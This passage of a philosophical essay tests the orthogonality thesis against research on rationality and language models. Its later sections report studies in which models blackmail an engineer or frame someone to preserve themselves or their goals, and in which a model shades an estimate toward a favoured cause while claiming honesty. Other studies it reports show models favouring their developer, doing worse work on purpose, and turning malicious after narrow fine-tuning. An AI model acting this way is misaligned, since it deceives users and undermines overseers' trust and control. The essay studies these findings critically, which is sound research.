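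Railton's hypothesis is about what normally happens when a mind learns. As Dung points out, Railton does not claim that every way of building a superintelligent machine would make it moral. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it could matter more in practice than an argument about what is possible. If moral concern usually develops along with general intelligence, an indifferent superintelligent machine would be possible but unlikely, and the case for expecting a catastrophe would be much weaker.

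Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists, but Railton cites research in which they show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as others. If that is right, psychopaths are poor evidence that someone as capable as Vera could exist, though the research cannot show whether their indifference causes the other problems or accompanies them.

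People with strongly "Machiavellian" personalities are a better comparison. Railton accepts that they can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and can prosper for a long time by taking advantage of others. He replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from being able to build and sustain one. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that a society of Machiavellians would ever have developed science. It is less reassuring about a single machine with their outlook, because the community it would exploit already exists.

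## People who score high on intelligence tests and still reason badly

Clever people who pursue ordinary goals badly are much more common than agents like Caligula or the paperclip maximiser, who pursue terrible or pointless goals extremely well. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has studied such people for decades. In the 1990s he coined "dysrationalia", on the model of "dyslexia", for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. "Intelligence" here means whatever intelligence tests measure, which may not be quite the skill Bostrom has in mind.

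Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define rational thinking as acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. Most people assume that intelligence tests measure this, but the questions look nothing like the ones psychologists use to study decisions. Critics of the tests usually complain that they leave out empathy, motivation or social skill. Stanovich and West point out that this complaint wrongly implies that the tests do cover thinking.

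Stanovich explains the gap by separating what people are able to do from what they are inclined to do. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) sets out his extension of this idea into a three-part model of the mind, which in effect divides deliberate thinking in two. One part is processing ability, such as being able to hold back a first answer while working out another. The other is a set of dispositions, such as the tendency to check an answer or look for evidence against one's own opinion. Intelligence tests measure the ability well, but someone can have plenty of it and seldom use it.

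In a well-known puzzle by Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The right answer is 5p. The arithmetic is easy, so people who get it wrong probably didn't check their answer. Frederick found that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong.

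### A question about a virus

Other mistakes come from not knowing a rule. In one of Stanovich and West's examples, a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus in people who have it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who do not. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is he to have the virus?

The most common answer is 95%. To see why this is wrong, imagine testing 1,000 people. One of them has the virus and tests positive. Of the other 999, about 50 test positive by mistake. That makes 51 positive results, only one of which is correct, so the chance is about 2%. In symbols,

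P(virus | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

Someone who believed the figure was 95% might agree to a risky treatment for a disease he almost certainly didn't have. He would be acting against his own goals, since he presumably wants to stay healthy.

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built many such questions into the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART, which they published in 2016 in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests, on topics such as probability, scientific reasoning and resistance to tempting first answers. *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book, describes a shorter version with 11 subtests that most people finish in under two hours. Stanovich told Hale (2016) that they had aimed to show that a comprehensive test was possible, and that producing a standardised one would take more work.

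### Which mistakes intelligent people avoid

Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on many tasks that involve probability or scientific reasoning. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common, which here is only about 4% to 12%.

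Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many classic biases had little or no correlation with cognitive ability. One was myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The statistics were really the Explorer's. Students in the top half of the sample for cognitive ability showed just as much myside bias as those in the bottom half.

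In another experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able people did avoid some other biases. One was denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because eight sounds like more. Another was belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. In tests of belief bias, experimenters typically tell people to accept a premise such as "all things that are smoked are good for the health" and to judge only what follows from it. The students who read about the cars got no such instruction, and each saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to compare the two. Stanovich takes this pattern to support his theory that high ability helps people set an opinion aside when something tells them to, but does not make them notice when they need to.

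Students at one university tend to have fairly similar test scores, which makes correlations look smaller. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had never been to college. One task used questions like the Linda problem, which describes a woman who sounds like a feminist activist. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Scores on this task correlated at .39 with scores on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns.

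Stanovich and West list the Linda problem among those that are quite independent of intelligence, but they are referring to experiments in which each person sees only one of the statements. Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both at once, so a careful reader could notice that one includes the other. A task in which people had to pick the cards that could disprove a rule correlated only .19 with Raven's matrices. The average participant solved fewer than one of its ten problems, so the task could not have distinguished people very well.

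Burgoyne and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what their rationality tasks had in common. This shared factor had a strong but far from perfect correlation with general intelligence (.54). After they accounted for general intelligence, the tasks still had something in common, mostly skill with probabilities.

They left one task out of the model because its results were so odd. Its questions were like the one about the virus, and people who did better on intelligence tests gave answers that were further from the truth (the correlation between Raven's score and size of error was .32). The scoring may explain some of this. In one question the right answer was 67%. Someone who knew enough to rely on the test's accuracy and answered 99.5% was off by more than 30 points, while someone who simply guessed 50% was off by only 17. But Stanovich and West (1998) studied over 900 people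 in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* and found that those who made the proper adjustment scored higher on tests of ability. Both results could be right if intelligent people are more likely to find the correct method and also more likely to be confidently wrong.

### Whether intelligence tests really miss much

The most damaging figure for Stanovich is in his own book, *The Rationality Quotient*, which reports a correlation of .695 between the full CART and a short test of analogies, antonyms and vocabulary. The two therefore share about 48% of their variation, and Ritchie (2017), in a review of the book, expected a fuller intelligence test to share even more with the CART. He concluded that intelligence tests do measure rationality to a substantial degree. He also criticised Stanovich, West and Toplak for declining to investigate whether the CART predicts anything important that an intelligence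 test does not. Without such evidence, the CART might largely be measuring intelligence under a new name.

Some evidence of this kind exists for other tests. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people with poorer decision-making skills reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers allowed for intelligence. Another result they cite is less helpful to Stanovich. After researchers accounted for scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, thinking dispositions explained only another 3% of the variation in rational thinking. One would expect more if dispositions were the main thing intelligence tests miss. The figure may be low partly because researchers often measure dispositions with questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and someone who never checks his reasoning may not know it.

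Ritchie seems right about the test as a whole. A correlation of nearly .7 is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence tests don't measure rational thinking. But it leaves half the variation unexplained, and an overall score can hide large differences between biases. Ritchie himself accepts that smart people can do stupid things. In the experiment with the two cars, for example, students who read about the German car were more likely to favour a ban than those who read about the American one, and the gap was no smaller among the more intelligent students.

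### Good reasoning and good goals

These findings raise a difficulty for Bostrom, who treats intelligence as almost the same thing as instrumental rationality, because they suggest that a mind can have a great deal of processing power and still choose poor means to its ends. Bostrom could reply that someone who often does so is simply less intelligent, in his sense, than her test scores suggest. That reply is consistent, but it implies that high scores are weaker evidence of his kind of intelligence than they appear. The factory owner who hears that her new machine scored very well on a test cannot assume that it will never misjudge how much steel it needs. Bostrom already allows that even a superintelligent agent might fall short of full instrumental rationality in some areas.

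The findings are much less informative about whether a goal can be irrational. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball or virus question wrong fails by the thin standards of rationality that Elster and others distinguish from broader ones. The right answer to the virus question is 2% whether someone wants to treat patients or to frighten them into buying a useless remedy, so Gibbard's Caligula could answer all such questions correctly.

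Stanovich and his colleagues have sometimes included adopting appropriate goals in their definition of rational thinking, which would make the concept much broader, but they have not proposed a way to test for it. The closest item on Stanovich and West's list of irrational tendencies is giving too much weight to short-term rewards at the expense of long-term well-being. This resembles Parfit's character who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. For most people it is a mistake about means, since they do want to be well off in ten years and will regret having spent their pension. If someone really cared less about his distant future and would never regret it, a psychologist who marked him down would have to say that he *ought* to care more. Parfit would agree with the psychologist, but no correlation with test scores could show that the person ought to care more.

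### "Rational" and "reasonable"

Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked Americans for the first three words that came to mind about people who behave rationally and people who behave reasonably. Their answers for both included thoughtfulness, calmness and intelligence. They also described rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair.

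Grossmann and colleagues then looked at how journalists use "rational" and "reasonable" in more than 5 billion words of online news. Among the 100 nouns that most often followed "rational", 33% concerned an individual or something abstract, and 4% concerned social situations or other circumstances. For "reasonable", the figures were 6% and 40%. They found similar differences in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

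The distinction between being rational and being reasonable also affects what people expect others to do. In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In three experiments, participants expected a reasonable person to give 7% to 20% more than a rational one. In another experiment, 1,116 people recalled a time when they had acted either rationally or reasonably before playing the game themselves. Those who recalled acting reasonably gave slightly more on average, $4.28 compared with $3.96. Participants also wanted a rational person to negotiate for them and a reasonable person to negotiate for the other side.

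Grossmann and colleagues repeated the dictator-game questions in Pakistan with about 600 bank employees, street merchants and villagers who mostly barter. The villagers and merchants clearly expected more generosity from reasonable people. The difference was smaller among the bank employees and could have been due to chance.

In ordinary speech, then, "rational" is close to Bostrom's thin concept, so he might not have confused the public by using it. "Reasonable" is thicker, but it differs from Parfit's substantive rationality, because Parfit thinks the man who chooses agony on a Tuesday is irrational, though the man treats nobody else unfairly. "Reasonable" also doesn't just mean "kind", since participants thought it reasonable, but not kind, to stop cooperating with someone who had just taken advantage of them.

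### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Although people associate "rational" with selfishness, they seem to associate "intelligent" with goodness. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 people, mostly in Britain. In one study, 695 people read that experts had found either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They then rated his or its other qualities on a seven-point scale. People rated the highly intelligent agent as more moral than the unintelligent one, and the description accounted for about 11% of the variation in their morality ratings. The inference from morality to intelligence was slightly stronger, at 15%.

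In another study, 739 people read about an agent that was low in one quality and then improved dramatically. Tom, a man, improved by taking a pill, and OmegaAI, a machine, improved through a breakthrough in machine learning. When the agent became more intelligent, people raised their estimate of its morality, by 0.89 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

A participant who calls an intelligent machine "moral" might mean only that it knows a lot about morality, as Vera does. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal an agent has, which is very nearly Bostrom's definition. Among 353 people, describing the agent as highly intelligent accounted for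 50% of the variation in ratings of competence and 16% in ratings of motivation.

The final study asked 365 people directly how a huge increase in intelligence would change the agent. The table gives the average expected increase divided by the standard deviation of the answers. On this scale, 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Expected increase in | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
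| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People expected a more intelligent machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, since a surgeon with better instruments can do more good and more harm. The expectation of more danger also makes it harder to dismiss the results as a halo effect, in which one good quality makes all the others look better. However, in some of the earlier studies people thought a more intelligent machine was no more dangerous, and in one they thought it was very slightly less so.

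The results may overstate how much people infer about an agent's motivation from its intelligence. Participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except its intelligence, so they had little else to base an answer on. One of the three questions about motivation asked how fair the agent was, including how far it tried to be unbiased and impartial, and some people may have taken bias to be a kind of error that a more capable machine would make less often. Even so, an increase of 0.92 is large, and one ambiguous question is unlikely to explain all of it.

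Myers and Everett worry that people who make this inference will trust machines for the wrong reason. More capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' safety training. If the public credits intelligence instead, it may see less need for that training.

None of this counts against the orthogonality thesis, as Myers and Everett accept. Someone can think that intelligent machines will usually be kind without denying that a cruel one could exist. Even if every participant had denied that possibility, their answers would be evidence only of what they believe, and common beliefs can be wrong. Most people who have not studied physics, for example, expect a heavy stone to fall faster than a light one.

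Surveys are better evidence about the meanings of words, because a word means roughly what its speakers use it to mean. If British English speakers decided that nothing cruel could count as "intelligent", Bostrom would need another word for the ability Caligula has. A change of vocabulary wouldn't settle the dispute about reasons. Parfit and Williams could agree on whether to call the man with the Tuesday operation "rational" and whether to call him "unreasonable", and still disagree about whether he has a reason on Monday to choose the operation that hurts less.

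## Ability, consistency and values in language models

The people who rated OmegaAI had to guess what it was like, but researchers can test real language models by asking the same question thousands of times, changing one word and comparing the answers. They usually measure a model's intelligence by how well it does tasks such as answering exam questions or fixing software. They measure structural rationality by checking whether its choices are consistent, for example by looking for circular preferences, and they infer its values from which options it picks.

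Each measure can mislead. A model may do a task badly from lack of effort rather than ability. Its choices can be consistent without expressing a preference, since a model that knows the populations of cities can rank them by population without having any preference about their size. A model's choices from a list may also have little to do with how it behaves when writing a program or giving advice.

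It is also unclear whether a language model has final goals. Developers train it first to predict text and then to act as an assistant. A stated preference for peace over war may only be the answer that such an assistant would be likely to give.

### Whether abler models choose more coherently

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked with the order reversed, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

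They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. To allow for a model that answers differently on different occasions, they let the utility of an outcome *x* vary randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If numbers fitted to some of a model's choices also predict the rest, the choices are coherent.

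Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more coherent preferences. Random choices would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The largest models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Structural rationality therefore seems to increase with ability, at least for choices of this kind.

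The choices were not always admirable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal preservation, though it does not show that any model would resist being changed. Reassuringly, larger models also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force.

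Larger models also had more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much the same text, but it could also be because intelligence leads to particular values. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need equally capable models trained on very different texts. A correlation among existing models shows how ability and values are related under present training, and it might not hold under different training.

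Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a single utility function describes a model's choices in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models to compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If a model had one ranking but applied it unreliably, then, for example, a model that picked A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

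The models broke this rule more often than random noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. A committee can likewise be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. If three members rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Describing the answers to the car dilemmas took one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and between two and three for humans.

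The method does not show that each ranking is a separate system of values, because it also found nearly five rankings in one model's answers about city populations, which have only one right order and should not depend on values. That model may have used different half-remembered facts on different occasions. These results also do not flatly contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a single utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still miss a pattern in the rest.

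Questionnaires about values face a similar difficulty. Researchers who use surveys to compare language models with human cultures often assume, without checking, that the results do not depend on the survey's design and that a model which agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested these assumptions in *Randomness, Not Representation* and found significant limitations in the surveys.

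### Whether the choices affect anything else

Even if a model's choices are perfectly coherent, its preferences might not affect how it behaves in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

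If the rankings motivated the models, entries written for a preferred outcome should have been better. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere. That seems right, but their result does not show that the preferences are empty. A conscientious translator who loves cats and dislikes dogs will translate equally well for a cats' home and a dogs' home. The models also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries beat entries with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. A researcher who used those entries to measure ability would have underestimated it.

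Games give another reason for caution. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences models show in one-off choices with those that best explain their play in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's pay-off and to the environment in the one-off choices than in the games.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values affected their behaviour where users would not want them to. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet depends on the answer, with money going to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other.

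In one run, a good cause would benefit if Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows it lowering its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying that it was being honest. Claude models also gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias.

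In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The writing competition gave a different result, perhaps because a transfer directly benefits someone, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of a prize. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases are small, and they do not assume that a model that favours its developer in one setting will do so in others.

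A paperclip maximiser would choose all its essays, moves in games and estimates about giraffes by how many paperclips they led to. The values in these experiments affect some tasks and not others, so they are weak evidence that the models have final goals of that kind.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish means from ends. Mazeika and colleagues described situations that could end well or badly, one with a 70% chance of the good ending and another with a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a planner should value the first situation at 7 and the second at 2. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The largest models also named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. But both results concern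 what models say they would choose, and a person can plan the events of a novel in the same way without wanting them to happen.

### Systematic and random mistakes

A capable agent with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again, whereas a muddled agent should go wrong in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study the mistakes of language models. They divided a model's error into two parts,

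error = bias² + variance,

where bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. They defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

Suppose an archer's arrows land on average 3 cm to the left of the target, with a variance of 16. Her error is 9 + 16 = 25, and her error-incoherence is 16/25, or 64%. After a year of practice, the average is 1 cm off and the variance is 4. Her error has fallen to 5, but her error-incoherence has risen to 80%. She is much more accurate and more consistent, but a larger share of her error is random.

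Hägele and colleagues gave models each task at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that was random. In the Qwen3 family, this share was smaller for larger models on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it tended to grow with model size, though that trend was noisy.

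Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The evidence supports this for models that are trying to do what their developers intended and sometimes fail. It is much less informative about a model whose training rewarded the wrong thing. A paperclip maximiser might answer every science question correctly until it had a chance to take over a steelworks, leaving no earlier errors to analyse. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that bias from a badly specified training objective will dominate as models become more capable.

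Some of the randomness is also easy to remove. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but not for irreversible actions such as deleting a company's records.

### Changing a model's values by further training

Researchers can train a model a little more and see whether its values change. Comparing existing models cannot show whether their values could have been different. Jan Betley and colleagues found that further training on nothing but insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told some users to electrocute themselves and said that humans should be wiped out. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

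In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

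Researchers traced much of the change in the altered models' behaviour to patterns of activity inside them, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the altered models improved their answers. Further training on just 200 harmless examples suppressed the misbehaviour in a model that had been trained on insecure code.

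A plausible explanation is that a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that further training changes which one it plays. The villain of a detective story may be as clever as the detective, so a model can change character without losing knowledge. This explanation also makes it harder to say whose final goals the experiments reveal, since the goals may belong only to the character the model is playing.

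If bad values appeared only in models that had become less intelligent, that would suggest a link between intelligence and good values, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both abilities and values in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject each model was trained on, because a model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, would give more of it.

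Since some misbehaviour was already common, they expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it. If *r* is the rate of misbehaviour before the training and *r′* the rate after it, the shift is

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The table shows results for five of the eight models, averaged over the 13 datasets. Capability is the average score on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions. An answer is coherent if a judge found it meaningful and relevant.

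| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. Ministral-3-14B changed most and also lost the most capability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on the tests but gave far fewer sensible answers to open questions, so the training impaired its abilities in a way the test scores did not measure.

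Gemma-4-31B is a clearer case. It lost almost no capability or coherence, and most kinds of misbehaviour hardly increased, but deception shifted by 0.425. The deception questions were difficult, and the models misbehaved on them 46% to 70% of the time even before the extra training. A shift of that size would take a model from 60% to 77%.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may be because their training method could alter only part of the model's unusual design. The result may therefore not be good evidence that the model has firmer values.

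These experiments show that a model can keep most of its measured ability while its values get considerably worse, which supports the orthogonality thesis for models at this level of ability. The experiments also show that a model's values are connected. For example, training a model only on bad advice about car maintenance may also make it malicious about other subjects.

### Dung's argument from reinforcement learning

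Dung, who argued that strong internalism would not make a superintelligent machine safe, also offers a more practical argument for the orthogonality thesis. Developers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which works with more or less any rule for giving rewards. If that rule determines a system's final goal, and the system's intelligence is its skill at collecting reward, then developers can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal.

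He points to systems that become very good at collecting rewards their designers specified badly. For example, some systems that play video games score points by going round in circles forever. The behaviour is pointless, but the system may still be better than any human at getting a high score.

But success in a video game is a narrow ability, and Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the general ability to solve complex problems in the real world. He notes that a reward must not be too rare, or the system will have nothing to learn from. A program rewarded only for finishing a long game may never finish it, while one rewarded for exploring and gathering materials may learn to play well. If general ability requires rewards for things like exploration, that would limit which goals this method can give a generally able system. The limit would not obviously favour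 kindness, because a system that values exploration could still be cruel.

Language models complicate the argument further because they acquire much of their general ability by predicting text, before they receive any rewards. Dung mentions a view that systems that learn only from examples cannot have goals. If that is right, rewards may give goals to a system that is already capable, and each reward would not need to produce general ability from scratch.

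The experiments on bad advice partly support this picture. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that could already reason well, for wrong answers on health, law, car maintenance or code, and it often became malicious more broadly. A simple reward was therefore enough to change a capable model's values. But the results also count against the assumption that a rule for rewards fixes a system's final goal, because the rule covered only answers on a particular subject and the model's behavior changed in many other ways.

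A capable model with bad values proves that this combination can exist at that level of ability. Failure to produce one would not rule it out, because researchers might have used the wrong method. Experiments on present models also cannot show what a far more intelligent model must be like.

### Anthropic's constitution and training on reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new version of a document it uses in training its models. It favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and explains most of the rules it contains. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct such rules itself. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that, to exercise good judgment in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic says in its announcement that giving reasons makes good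 values more likely to develop during training.

Four months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments relevant to this hope, mostly on older Claude models. They used fictional situations in which a model can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something terrible, such as blackmailing an engineer or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

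In another set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. A small number of these worked as well as 28 times as many of the first kind, even though giving advice is quite unlike deciding whether to blackmail somebody. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

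The model might only have learned to recite the constitution. Vera, the professor who keeps the wallet, could pass an examination on it too. Kutasov and colleagues considered this risk and found that models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that the training affected more than their memory. But they also found that models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

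It is harder to say whether the training made the models responsive to reasons or gave them new goals. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, an outside commentary by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes the constitution as an attempt to instil the values Anthropic wants by discussing the reasons for them. On that description, Anthropic has already chosen the values and uses the reasons to teach them.

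One useful experiment would be to train a second model on equally thoughtful arguments for a bad conclusion, such as that paperclips matter more than people. If this model applied its arguments to new situations as readily as the first, training on reasons would be an effective way to teach any values, good or bad. Kutasov and colleagues did not try this. The experiments on bad advice suggest that bad values can spread to new situations too, though those models learned from bad answers rather than arguments.

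Researchers could also test a model on a case where a reason it has learned doesn't apply. Suppose its training examples show an assistant refusing to share medical records because patients could suffer if strangers read them. A patient then asks the model to send her file to her new doctor. The model will send it if it has learned the reason for the refusals, but not if it has only learned to refuse.

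That would be a real difference in understanding, and it would matter to the patient. It would not settle the dispute between Hume's followers and Parfit's, because both would expect the model to send the file. Hume's followers could say that the model has acquired the goal of protecting patients and has worked out what serves it, while Parfit's could say that it recognises a reason to protect them.
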